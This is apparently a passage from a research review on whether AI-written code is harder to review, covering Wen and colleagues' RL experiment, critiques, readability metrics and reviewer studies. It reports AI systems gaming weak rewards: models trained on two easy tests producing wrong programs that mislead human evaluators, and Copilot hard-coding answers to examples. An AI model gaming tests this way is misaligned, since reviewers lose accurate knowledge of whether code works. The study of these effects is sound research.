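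In one pair of wrong programs for the same problem, the initial model's program had its main logic in a short function called `check`, where evaluators easily found the error. The trained model's program had no helper functions, just nested loops and `if` statements. Evaluators put more effort into writing tests for it, and it passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's clearer program.

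A second pair of programs is better evidence that readability mattered. Because the initial model's program was clearly structured, evaluators noticed without tests that it didn't handle one condition. They struggled to follow the trained model's program, wrote three tests, and were misled when it passed all three. The clearer program was again closer to being right, passing 58.1% of the APPS tests against 32.6% for the other. But the team picked these pairs as illustrations, and the two programs in each pair contain different bugs, so one bug may have been easier to see.

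The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one problem, people queue for a cinema ticket that costs 25 roubles, each holding a single note worth 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The program must determine whether the clerk, who starts with no money, can give everyone change. For each person, the initial model's program read the notes of the two people ahead without checking that there were two. Evaluators rejected it because they expected it to crash at the front of the queue.

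The first program wouldn't have crashed in Python, because position −1 in a list means the last item. It would have looked at the person at the back of the queue instead. The evaluators correctly judged the program wrong, but part of their reasoning was mistaken. The trained model's program had no similarly suspicious line, and it passed all five tests they wrote. Readability had little to do with this, since the suspicious line in the first program was easy to read.

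### Training on every test instead

The team also trained a version that was rewarded only if its program passed every test for a problem, and had evaluators judge its programs for 160 of the 250 problems. This version solved more problems than the initial model. Approval and the false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward, and evaluators' confidence matched their accuracy better.

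So the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning as such, made people miss more bugs. This control can't show whether readability played a part, because Wen and colleagues compared helper functions and complexity only between the initial model's programs and those of the model trained on two tests. If the programs from the model trained on all tests were just as complex but misled far fewer people, the complexity would look like a side effect. If they were as clear as the initial model's, the proposed explanation would be more plausible.

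### A critique of the setup

Chandna and colleagues went through the experiment's code and found two limits that are missing from the paper. During training, the software cut off any problem description longer than 384 tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one), which affected roughly a third of the descriptions. It also stopped the model's answers at 384 tokens.

A program that exceeds the length limit is cut off and will probably fail its tests, so the model may have learned to write denser code to stay under the limit. The critics also suggested that a model that saw only part of a problem might add extra branches to cover cases the missing text could have described. In either case, the code would be tangled because of the setup, not because of training on approval.

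Their stronger evidence is about the other half of the paper, where models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. In the original experiment, the reward model wasn't given the story, so it had no way to check which answers were correct. The model in training was given only the beginning, which almost nine times out of ten wasn't enough to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and improved the prompts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

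They also tried the newer model and prompts with the stories cut short again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. It had fallen when they re-ran the original setup, so missing text can't be the whole explanation for that drop, which may have depended on the particular model or prompts.

The critics didn't re-run the programming experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations. For programming, they checked only the lengths of the texts and the accuracy of the initial model, which was about 35%, similar to the original. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the two limits explained most of the programming result.

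The original team replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. They wanted to simulate imperfect supervision, which for programming meant evaluators with little time to write tests. They still called the result unintended because they hadn't asked the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do this.

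That is a reasonable defence of the two-test reward, but it doesn't show whether the length limits caused the tangled code. They could have done so even if such limits are common in practice, and in that case a developer could fix the problem by raising them.

Evaluators were much better at judging programs from the all-tests control, which presumably ran under the same limits. If it did, the limits alone can't explain why evaluators approved so many more wrong programs after the two-test training, although the limits could still explain why the code was dense.

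A typical APPS solution seems to fit well within the 384-token output limit, so the limit may not have mattered for most problems. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a dataset from a filtered part of APPS, and its solutions averaged 152 tokens. The filtering may have removed some of the longer ones.

### Did the tangles cause the misses?

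The training directly rewarded programs for passing easy tests, so we'd expect more wrong programs to pass the evaluators' tests even if every program stayed as readable as before.

This effect could be large enough to explain the whole result. Suppose evaluators approve a wrong program only when it passes their tests and they fail to find the bug by reading the code. Suppose they miss 60% of bugs when reading, whether the code is clear or tangled. If half of the initial model's wrong programs pass the evaluators' tests, the false positive rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If 80% of the trained model's wrong programs pass, the rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

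I made up those inputs, but they give almost exactly the rates that Wen and colleagues measured, without assuming any effect of readability. Other inputs fit just as well. If the share that pass the evaluators' tests rose only from 50% to 60%, evaluators reading the code would have to miss 80% of the bugs in the trained model's programs to produce the same 48%, and readability would then account for most of the rise. The comments from evaluators who struggled to follow the code suggest that readability contributed something, but no published work shows how much.

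One fairly direct way to test whether tangled code makes bugs harder to find is to rewrite the trained model's wrong programs more clearly, with helper functions and simpler conditions, and give the two versions to different evaluators. Each rewrite should produce the same outputs as the original on every test, including the incorrect outputs. If evaluators recognize more of the rewritten programs as wrong, the tangled structure was the obstacle. Another way is to make some of the initial model's wrong programs more tangled and see whether evaluators miss more of them.

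The other way is to hide the code from some evaluators and let them run only tests. If they approve as many of the trained model's wrong programs as evaluators who can see the code do, reading the code wasn't helping evaluators catch the errors in those programs. This would take less work, because nobody has to rewrite anything.

### Why did the code become more complex?

Training can select for code that confuses people only if the reward depends on someone reading the code. Here the reward came from running two tests, so something else must have made the code more complex.

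Code that deals with special cases is one possibility. A program can pass easy tests by checking for a few familiar situations, and each check adds a branch. Here is a made-up wrong solution to the cinema problem:

```python
def can_give_change(notes):
    for i, note in enumerate(notes):
        if note == 50:
            if i < 1 or notes[i-1] != 25:
                return False
        elif note == 100:
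            if i < 2 or notes[i-2] + notes[i-1] != 75:
                return False
    return True
```

It looks for the right change in the notes of the last one or two people. It gets simple queues right, such as 25 then 50 (yes), 50 alone (no), and 25 then 100 (no). But it wrongly answers "no" to 25, 25, 50, 50, because it forgets that the clerk still has a note from earlier. A correct solution keeps count of the notes in the till:

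```python
def can_give_change(notes):
    n25 = 0
    n50 = 0
    for note in notes:
        if note == 25:
            n25 += 1
        elif note == 50:
            n50 += 1
            n25 -= 1
        elif n50 > 0:
            n50 -= 1
            n25 -= 1
        else:
            n25 -= 3
        if n25 < 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The wrong version is shorter than the correct one but has a higher cyclomatic complexity, 8 compared with 6. If the trained model wrote a lot of code like the wrong version, its wrong programs would be more complex and pass easy tests. Complexity and missed bugs would then rise together without either causing the other.

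The length limits are another possible cause. They could have discouraged helper functions, because defining one and each call to it take a few tokens. They explain the extra complexity less well, because branches use tokens too.

The two measures also overlap, because McCabe's score is calculated separately for each routine. In the clearer program of the 26.8% and 58.3% pair, `check` scores 5 and the main part scores 2. If the model had put the same decisions all in the main part, that single routine would score 6. So some of the reported rise in complexity could come from the loss of helper functions, which the other measure already counts.

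The style may also have drifted. The initial model had learned to imitate solutions written by people, but the two-test reward did not favor programs that resembled them. If tangled programs passed slightly more often for any reason, training would have made them more common.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone retrained the model:

| Possible cause | When wrong programs should become more complex |
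|---|---|
| Special-case code | With the two-test reward, but much less with the all-tests reward |
| Length limits | With either reward, but only while the limits are in place |
| Drift away from human style | With either reward, even without the limits |
| Selection for confusing evaluators | Only when the reward depends on someone reading the code |

Training with each of the two rewards, with and without the limits, would distinguish between the first three explanations. Measuring the complexity of the trained model's correct programs would also help. If those had become equally complex, special-case code would be a poor explanation, because code that handles only a few special cases is usually wrong.

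Testing the fourth needs a different reward, based on verdicts from people who have read the programs or on a model trained to predict those verdicts. This experiment is much more expensive than the others, but it alone would test the claim people usually take from the paper. It should include a comparison group trained on verdicts from people who can run the programs but not see the code. If complexity rose only when raters could read the code, that would be good evidence that training selects for code that confuses them. Complexity could also fall, if raters reject code they can't follow.

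### Weak tests in a later experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated the programming experiment with human evaluators. The closest later work, Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), compares rewards based on weak and strong tests but doesn't measure readability. Zhang trained three small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came either from the original tests, about three per task, or from a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

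With the weak tests, the main model earned 8.4 points more reward during training. But on new tasks it did almost as well as the version trained on the strong tests, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). Both versions improved slightly over the starting model.

The weak tests did reward a lot of wrong code. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the main model that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

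However, these mistakes didn't become more common as training went on, and the models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through and didn't teach the models new ones.

The training method helps to explain why. It generates eight programs for a task and favours those with a higher reward than the group's average. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. It favours wrong programs over correct ones only when the wrong ones are the only ones that pass, which happened in 12 to 14% of the groups that had any passing programs.

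This is some evidence against the idea that a weak reward quickly teaches a model to write special-case code. But Wen and colleagues picked the easiest tests, and their problems were probably much harder, so their model may have been able to get more reward by passing easy tests without solving the problem. Zhang also warns against applying the result to bigger models or longer training.

### What reinforcement learning does to style

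Training a model to pass tests can change how it writes code, even when nobody intends it to. In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the task was to fix bugs in Python programs written for programming competitions. The prompt told the model to correct the code and not to rewrite everything from scratch, but a model trained only to pass tests learned to rewrite the programs anyway.

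This matters to a reviewer even if the new code is readable. A reviewer can check the addition of `or year % 400 == 0` to `is_leap_year` in seconds. If a model replaces the whole function, the reviewer has to understand it all again, and the replacement could have a new bug that the tests don't cover.

Damani and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adding a second model, which learned to distinguish human fixes from the first model's fixes. The reward for a program that passed its tests then depended on the probability the second model assigned to a human having written it. This raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the test-only reward, while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. So the rewriting wasn't needed to fix the bugs. However, the experiment measured the size of the edits, not how easy they were to review.

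Other rewards also change how models write code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared a model trained to write fast programs with one trained only to pass tests. In 47% of the pairs that could be classified, the speed-trained model did better because it handled input and output more efficiently, and in only 6% because it used an improved algorithm. The model mostly learned a programming habit that saves time on this kind of problem, which may or may not make the code harder to read.

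Rewarding good style directly can produce useless code. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for avoiding flaws that an automatic checker could find, and it learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. They therefore combined the checker with tests.

Rewarding style doesn't have to make code less correct, however. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two models on scores from Pylint, a tool that flags likely errors, poor style and excess complexity. One model then solved 67.1% of a standard set of problems, compared with 53.9% when trained on tests instead. The other did about equally well with either reward on two of the three problem sets. The first model's gain probably came more from Pylint's error checks than from its style checks. The results are pass rates, so they don't show whether the code became easier to read.

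Training on real human approval may affect code style differently from training on the two-test reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, describes earlier research in which much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. For code, a preference for length could lead to more comments and explanation as easily as to tangled logic. Added comments and explanation would fit the concern that wrong code looks right better than the concern that it is convoluted. But Kadam found no study measuring how this bias affects code quality.

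Kadam also trained two open models with a reward that combined tests and automatic checkers. After training, their code had fewer of the problems that the checkers look for, but it was about as complex as before when the original and trained versions could each choose the best of four attempts. In a comparison of thirteen current models, stronger models tended to write cleaner code. This is evidence against the idea that modern training steadily makes code more tangled, although comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of any one part of their training.

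## How readable is the code that current models write?

Kadam's finding that stronger models tend to write cleaner code is based mostly on automatic scores. Most other large comparisons of model-written and human code also rely on them, because having people read tens of thousands of programs would cost too much. A score helps predict missed bugs only if it reflects how well people understand the code, and the common scores do this less well than one would expect from their names.

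### What goes into the scores

Cyclomatic complexity counts decisions but ignores how deeply they are nested. SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, designed cognitive complexity to account for nesting. An `if` or a loop adds one point, plus another for each structure around it. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) gives the example of an `if`, a `for` loop and a `while` loop. They score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 if each is inside the one before, but 3 if they follow one another. The cyclomatic complexity is 4 either way.

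A run of identical logical operators adds only one point, however long it is. By these rules, `is_leap_year` scores 1 for cognitive complexity and `chk` scores 6, compared with 2 and 5 for cyclomatic complexity. The gap is wider for cognitive complexity because two of the `if` statements in `chk` are nested inside others. Both scores ignore names and comments.

Learned readability models use more of the text. To build one, researchers ask people to judge short pieces of code, then train a statistical model to predict those judgements from features of the code. Buse and Weimer had 120 people label 100 snippets as readable or not, and used features such as the number of branches, loops, comments and blank lines. Scalabrino and co-authors later added features of the wording, such as how specific the names are and how well the comments match the code.

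These models learn from opinions, so they predict whether code looks readable. Code that looks readable can still be hard to understand. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, give the example of four lines of Android code that fetch the cookies for a web address. The lines are short and the names are meaningful, so every readability model the paper discusses would rate them readable. But a programmer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call might fail or return nothing.

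### How well the scores predict understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, including cyclomatic complexity, readability features and the participant's experience, and found that no single one tracked how well people understood code. They showed 63 participants up to eight snippets each and asked whether they understood them. Anyone who said yes then answered three questions that checked their understanding. Combining the measures helped, but the predictions were still too inaccurate to be useful.

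*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tested cognitive complexity, which wasn't among the 121 metrics, on data from ten earlier experiments with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets.

| What the experiments measured | Snippets | Average correlation with cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 327 | 0.54 |
| Ratings of how understandable the code was | 203 | −0.29 |
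| Correct answers | 269 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity linked to concentration | 12 | 0.00 |

People took longer over code with a higher score and rated it as harder, but they got only slightly fewer answers right. Correlations between the score and correct answers ranged from −0.52 to 0.57 across six experiments. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for the difficulty by spending more time on the code, as Lubo Argumedo's participants may have done with nested code.

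The score would predict how long one reviewer needs much less well than its correlation with time suggests. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the times for each snippet before comparing them with its score, which removes most of the differences between readers. Only one of the ten experiments asked people to find a bug, and it contributed times for six functions but no success rates.

The brain data come from an experiment by Peitek and colleagues, in which 16 students worked out the output of 12 code snippets in a scanner. Higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with lower concentration, the opposite of what we'd expect if complexity scores measured difficulty. The team warned that the sample was small and that they hadn't chosen the snippets to test this, so the result is weak evidence either way.

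Lavazza and colleagues used a task much closer to code review. Three master's students found and fixed faults in 32 methods from two open-source projects, and the researchers tried to predict how long each repair would take. Their best models, which used one or two scores, were off by about 30% on average, and cognitive complexity did no better than older measures. The students had tests and no time limit, and they eventually fixed every fault, so this experiment, too, shows only how complexity relates to time, not whether a reviewer would have missed the fault.

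Observing programmers as they read code is a better way to judge its readability than measuring the code itself. *NRevisit* (2025) used an eye tracker to count how often programmers looked back at each region of code, and the counts correlated at 0.91 or higher with mental effort measured from brain waves. But somebody has to read every program for this method to work, and a reader can work hard and still miss a bug.

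### Single functions from frontier models

In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared human code with code from five of the strongest models at the time on 2,735 Python tasks. For 1,000 of the tasks, the human version was a function from an open-source project, and the models got a plain-language description of what it did. The other 1,735 were exercises from the website LeetCode, where the human version was the most upvoted solution. All the human code dated from before 2022, so people almost certainly wrote it without a chatbot.

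To score the code, the team trained a new readability model on 360 snippets that people had labelled, using features from four earlier models. Its output matched the labels about three-quarters of the time. Random errors at that rate should largely average out over thousands of programs, but systematic errors wouldn't. The model could easily score patterns wrongly if they are common in AI-written code but rare in its training snippets.

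| Model | More readable than the human version: open-source functions | More readable than the human version: LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 60.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| All five | 57.5% | 51.2% |

Across 13,263 pairs of programs, the models' code scored slightly higher overall. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but the effect size was small, at 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did better against ordinary project code than against popular LeetCode solutions, perhaps because people vote for solutions that are easy to read.

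Code with similar readability scores can have different problems. Two of the researchers read a sample of 1,000 pairs and labelled the problems in the lower-scoring program of each. The pairs used the most readable of the five models' answers for each task. The paper doesn't make clear how many programs the labels cover, so this table gives each problem's share of the labels.

| Problem | Share of labels on human code | Share of labels on model code |
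|---|---|---|
| Needless complexity | 19% | 33% |
| Redundant comments | 1% | 17% |
| Poor names | 10% | 15% |
| Poor structure | 11% | 11% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Missing comments | 27% | 7% |
| Other | 6% | 7% |

When human code was hard to read, it was often because the author hadn't bothered to explain it or tidy it up. The models tended to write too much. Here is a made-up example with several of their typical faults:

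```python
def is_adult(person):
    # Get the age of the person
    age = person.age
    # Check whether the age is at least 18
    if age >= 18:
        result = True
    else:
        result = False
    # Return the result
    return result
```

The single line `return person.age >= 18` would do the same job. The padding is unlikely to make anyone miss a bug in a function this short, and unnecessary assignments didn't cause significantly more mistakes in Gopstein and colleagues' four-line programs. But in a change with hundreds of functions padded like this, a reviewer would have several times as much to read, and the comments wouldn't help because they only repeat the code.

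Ye and colleagues also noticed that models called outside libraries without explaining what the calls did. They count this as a problem even when the library is real and the call is valid. As with the Android cookies, the line may look fine, but a reviewer who doesn't know the library has to look it up or trust the name.

### What prompting changes

Ye and colleagues then tested whether better prompts make the code more readable. For each of 328 short problems, they gave Claude 4.6 the prompt in 16 versions, adding or removing elements such as examples, a persona or a description of the desired style. Adding a style description or a list of things to avoid to a bare request made the code significantly more readable. When they removed elements from a prompt that had all of them, only removing the function's signature (its name, parameters and types) made a significant difference. They report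 the statistical significance of these differences but not their size. All the elements together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability.

Kadam got a less encouraging result. With one attempt per task, prompts that asked for better code increased the number of maintainability issues that automatic checkers found, on every model tested, and hardly changed complexity. The two results may be compatible. Readability scores depend on layout and wording, which a language model can improve without simplifying any logic. Longer code with more explanation also contains more for a checker to flag.

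### Code smells in older models

A code smell is a sign that code may be hard to maintain, even if it works. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) counted smells in Java programs for 1,000 tasks, half from textbooks and half from the question site Stack Overflow. The reference solutions averaged 19.4 violations of the code checkers' rules. Solutions from the four models tested averaged between 27.6 and 35.8, or 42% to 85% more.

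Indentation violations account for almost four-fifths of the extra smells, and they make this result look much worse than Ye and colleagues'. The models' programs averaged 20.7 of these violations, compared with 11.1 in the reference solutions. A checker can report a violation on every line of a neatly indented program if it is set for a different number of spaces, and a longer program has more lines to report. Without indentation violations, the models' excess falls from 63% to about 32%.

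The "excessive complexity" category is also misleading. The models' code had 70% more of these violations, but more than 99% of them were lines that were too long. In an earlier study, however, the same team found that ChatGPT's code was more complex than human code by cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and length.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Most programmers use a model to keep changing the same project, not just to write one isolated function, so small faults could build up. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this buildup in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once.

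The researchers found 806 GitHub projects with a Cursor configuration file and took the date of the first such file as the adoption date, usually between August 2024 and March 2025. As a control group, they chose 1,380 projects that never added such a file but had the same main language and a similar history of activity. They then compared how much each group changed over the same months, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change in the first group is the effect of Cursor.

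Projects added three to five times as many lines in the month they adopted Cursor, but the gain disappeared after two months. Complexity rose and stayed high for the six months that the researchers tracked. On average, total cognitive complexity was 41.6% higher than they would have expected without Cursor, and automatic checks produced 30.3% more warnings.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method, however:

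| Method | Estimated effect on total cognitive complexity |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | +41.6% |
| Older standard method | +26.0% |
| Separate estimates for each month's adopters, then averaged | −3.8% (not significant) |
| Month-to-month model with stronger controls for codebase size | +9% |

The negative estimate comes with a wide margin of error, from roughly −23% to +20%. That range includes the 9% estimate but not the 41.6% one. He and colleagues give reasons to prefer their main method, such as the small number of projects that adopted Cursor in some months, but they advise caution about the results on quality. (Their discussion also mentions an increase of 25%, which matches neither their main estimate nor the 9%.)

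The 9% estimate is the most relevant to readability because adding code can raise total complexity without making any function harder to read. For example, if a project has 100 functions, each with a cognitive complexity of 5, and an agent adds 40 more with the same score, the total rises by 40%. In the month-to-month model, codebase size explained most of the rise in complexity, and Cursor had no significant effect on warnings.

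He and colleagues consider the remaining 9% strong evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human code. That seems too confident. The comparison projects may also have used AI tools, and teams with an agent may take on more complicated features, which would add essential complexity. On the other hand, a Cursor configuration file shows only that somebody tried the tool. The effects were larger in projects where the people who edited these files made most of the changes, as we'd expect if Cursor was responsible.

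### Why the results differ

The three studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Ye and colleagues scored how readable each function looked, Paul and colleagues counted broken rules, and He and colleagues added up complexity over whole projects. The same model-written code could look as tidy as human code, break more indentation rules and increase a project's total complexity.

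The studies also compared AI-generated code with different kinds of human code. Textbook answers and highly rated Stack Overflow posts are probably neater than the average function in an open-source project, so the models' code would look worse next to them.

Code can also get worse as a model keeps adding to a project, and a test of single functions can't detect this. Kadam describes a benchmark called SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure deteriorated. Telling the agents to care about quality improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline.

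Evidence about duplicated code is mixed. Ye and colleagues rarely saw it within a function, and He and colleagues found no significant increase across projects. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a lot of copying between files, but it relied on detectors to guess which code a model had written.

The age of the models probably matters too. Paul and colleagues tested models from 2021 to 2023, the projects in the Cursor study used models available from 2024 to mid-2025, and Ye and colleagues tested newer ones. Since Kadam found that maintainability improves with capability, at least some of the older problems have probably become less common. But nobody has run the same test on old and new models with everything else held constant, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from age.

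Leaving out incorrect programs explains less of the difference between the two studies' results than one might expect. Ye and colleagues excluded LeetCode solutions that failed the tests, but these were only about 3% of all the programs. Paul and colleagues kept every program, including the quarter to half of each model's programs that were wrong. But the correct programs alone still averaged at least 30.6 violations for every model, compared with 19.4 for the reference solutions.

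### Is wrong code less readable than correct code?

Average readability is a poor guide to how often reviewers miss bugs, because they can miss bugs only in code that has them. If a model's incorrect programs are harder to read than its correct ones, the average understates how hard their bugs are to find. Hard-to-read code would then also be a useful warning sign of bugs.

Two of the studies made this comparison, though only briefly. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in readability between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed (*p* = 0.27). They don't give the size of either group or of the difference. Paul and colleagues got different results for different models:

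| Model | Smells per correct program | Smells per wrong program | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 0.24 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 30.6 | 33.9 | 0.04 |
| Codex | 35.6 | 36.4 | 0.58 |
| Falcon-7B | 32.1 | 23.7 | Below 0.001 |

For three of the models, wrong programs had slightly more smells than correct ones, but the difference was significant only for Gemini Pro, and barely so. Falcon's wrong programs had far fewer smells than its correct ones. Falcon was the weakest model, with 47% of its programs correct, so some of its failures may have been short, incomplete answers with little code for the checkers to flag.

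Neither comparison controls for the difficulty of the task. Hard problems tend to need more complicated code, and models also get them wrong more often, so difficulty alone could make wrong programs look more complex. Despite this possible bias, the differences were small for most of these models. This suggests that wrong code usually looks about as tidy as correct code, which fits Spinellis's worry about plausible mistakes better than the idea that bugs are found in unusually messy programs. But the scores are crude, and most of the smells were about indentation.

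Wen and colleagues' complexity results don't answer the question either, because they compare one model's wrong programs with another's. A better test would be to have one model solve each problem many times, then compare its correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. That would remove most of the effect of problem difficulty, and existing tools could compute the scores. People would then have to review a sample of both correct and incorrect solutions, because a small difference in readability might not change how many wrong programs they accept.

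## How people review code they know came from an AI

People may review a change differently if they know an AI wrote it, however tidy the code looks. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers who distrust language models may read more carefully, which would offset some of the difficulty of reviewing the code. Spinellis fears that reviewers who have got used to good suggestions may check less. AI-written code also differs from human code in other ways, so the cleanest experiments show people the same code with and without an AI label.

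### The same code with and without a label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included in each label the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each labelled passage appeared without a label for other participants, so differences between the passages can't explain the results.

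Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially the complex ones. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) on a six-line passage. It made almost no difference on very short passages.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of the eye's jumps between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The jumps were about as long with the label as without it, although many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time but weren't more thorough. That may be a bit harsh, because someone can check a function twice by reading it the same way each time, without changing the length of the jumps.

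The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped anyone find bugs, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them. They also told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at buggy code for longer tended to find more bugs. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs that fooled them more often.

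Some of the extra looking may also have come from having the prompt rather than from knowing that an AI wrote the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between prompt and code to see whether they matched. Seven treated it as documentation and read it to find out what the code did, and two did both. Checking the code against the prompt may help a reviewer notice a missing rule, but reading the prompt as a description of the code could mislead a reviewer just as a reassuring comment can.

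Twelve participants said the label changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for style and consistency problems, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If Spinellis is right that AI mistakes tend to look plausible, the more trusting reviewers were checking for the wrong problems.

The label can also change how people judge convoluted code. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looks strange. If many reviewers think like this, labelling AI-written code could help them catch some bugs in convoluted code, because they would no longer assume the complexity had a reason.

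In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to accept or reject six patches (small changes that fix a bug) to a Java charting library. They attributed three patches, chosen at random, to an automated repair tool and the other three to a human programmer. Students spent just under six minutes on a patch in either case, but they looked more at the code when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

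That is a sensible response to automated repair tools, which often produce patches that pass the tests without properly fixing the bug. We don't know whether it helped. The students correctly judged 65% of the machine-labelled patches and 60% of the human-labelled ones. With only about 30 judgements of each kind, the label's true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a drop of roughly 20 percentage points to a gain of 30.

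Reviewers rated patches more readable and better in style when they were labelled as human-written, even though the labels were random. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a similar case, in which participants admitted a bias against computer-generated code and excused it by calling the code too complex, although a person had written it. So when reviewers complain that AI-written code is hard to read, they may partly be reacting to who they think wrote it.

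Yet the students in Bertram and colleagues' study also rated the machine-labelled patches higher for overall quality and were more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine. Inexperience might explain this, since Bertram and colleagues cite work by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) describes studies by Alarcon and colleagues in which developers instead trusted human-written patches more. Students' trust in AI therefore does not reliably predict how professionals will behave.

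### Telling people that Copilot wrote the bugs

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants, mostly students, to check and repair code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in three small Java projects. The code contained real mistakes by Copilot. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, the code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about where it came from.

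| | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 |
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Average uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Effort, as participants rated it | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 never realised that an AI had written the code. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs and worse on one. The difference in the overall rate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

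This is the best evidence that knowing the source helps, but it isn't strong. With 14 people in each group, a few better programmers in the informed group could account for much of the gap. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more during the repairs (*p* = 0.09), so some of the extra fixes may have come from the tool. The experiment measured repairs, so bugs that participants spotted but couldn't fix in time didn't count. Everyone also knew they had to check and repair the code, so they were unlikely to show the complacency that Spinellis worries about.

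Participants' comments fit both sides of the argument about readability. Eleven of the 28 praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, some for its descriptive names and detailed comments. But in one task Copilot had used `if` statements to hard-code the answers to the examples, which confused several people. One at first assumed that the numbers had a special meaning. Reviewers usually assume that odd code has a purpose, but that assumption is less safe when a model wrote the code.

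### How many mistakes people catch

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues measured detection more directly, but they tested single statements about code, not whole programs. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 about what the function returns. Participants had to assume the function was correct and say whether the assertion described it correctly.

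The participants accepted about 74% of the correct assertions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of all assertions were wrong, 41% of the ones they accepted would still be wrong, so their checking would have removed little of the problem. They also gave no sign of knowing when they had failed, because their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

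Four out of five assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. These comments didn't improve accuracy overall. People did worse with inaccurate or incomplete comments than with accurate ones, yet even the poor comments made them more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99). *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that explanations make people rely more on AI recommendations even when the explanations are wrong. Long explanations of AI-generated code may therefore increase reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy.

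Experienced maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, seem harder to satisfy. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. Most of the patches had passed their automated tests, and the maintainers knew that such testing had taken place. They didn't know which patches came from an AI, although they may have guessed from the style.

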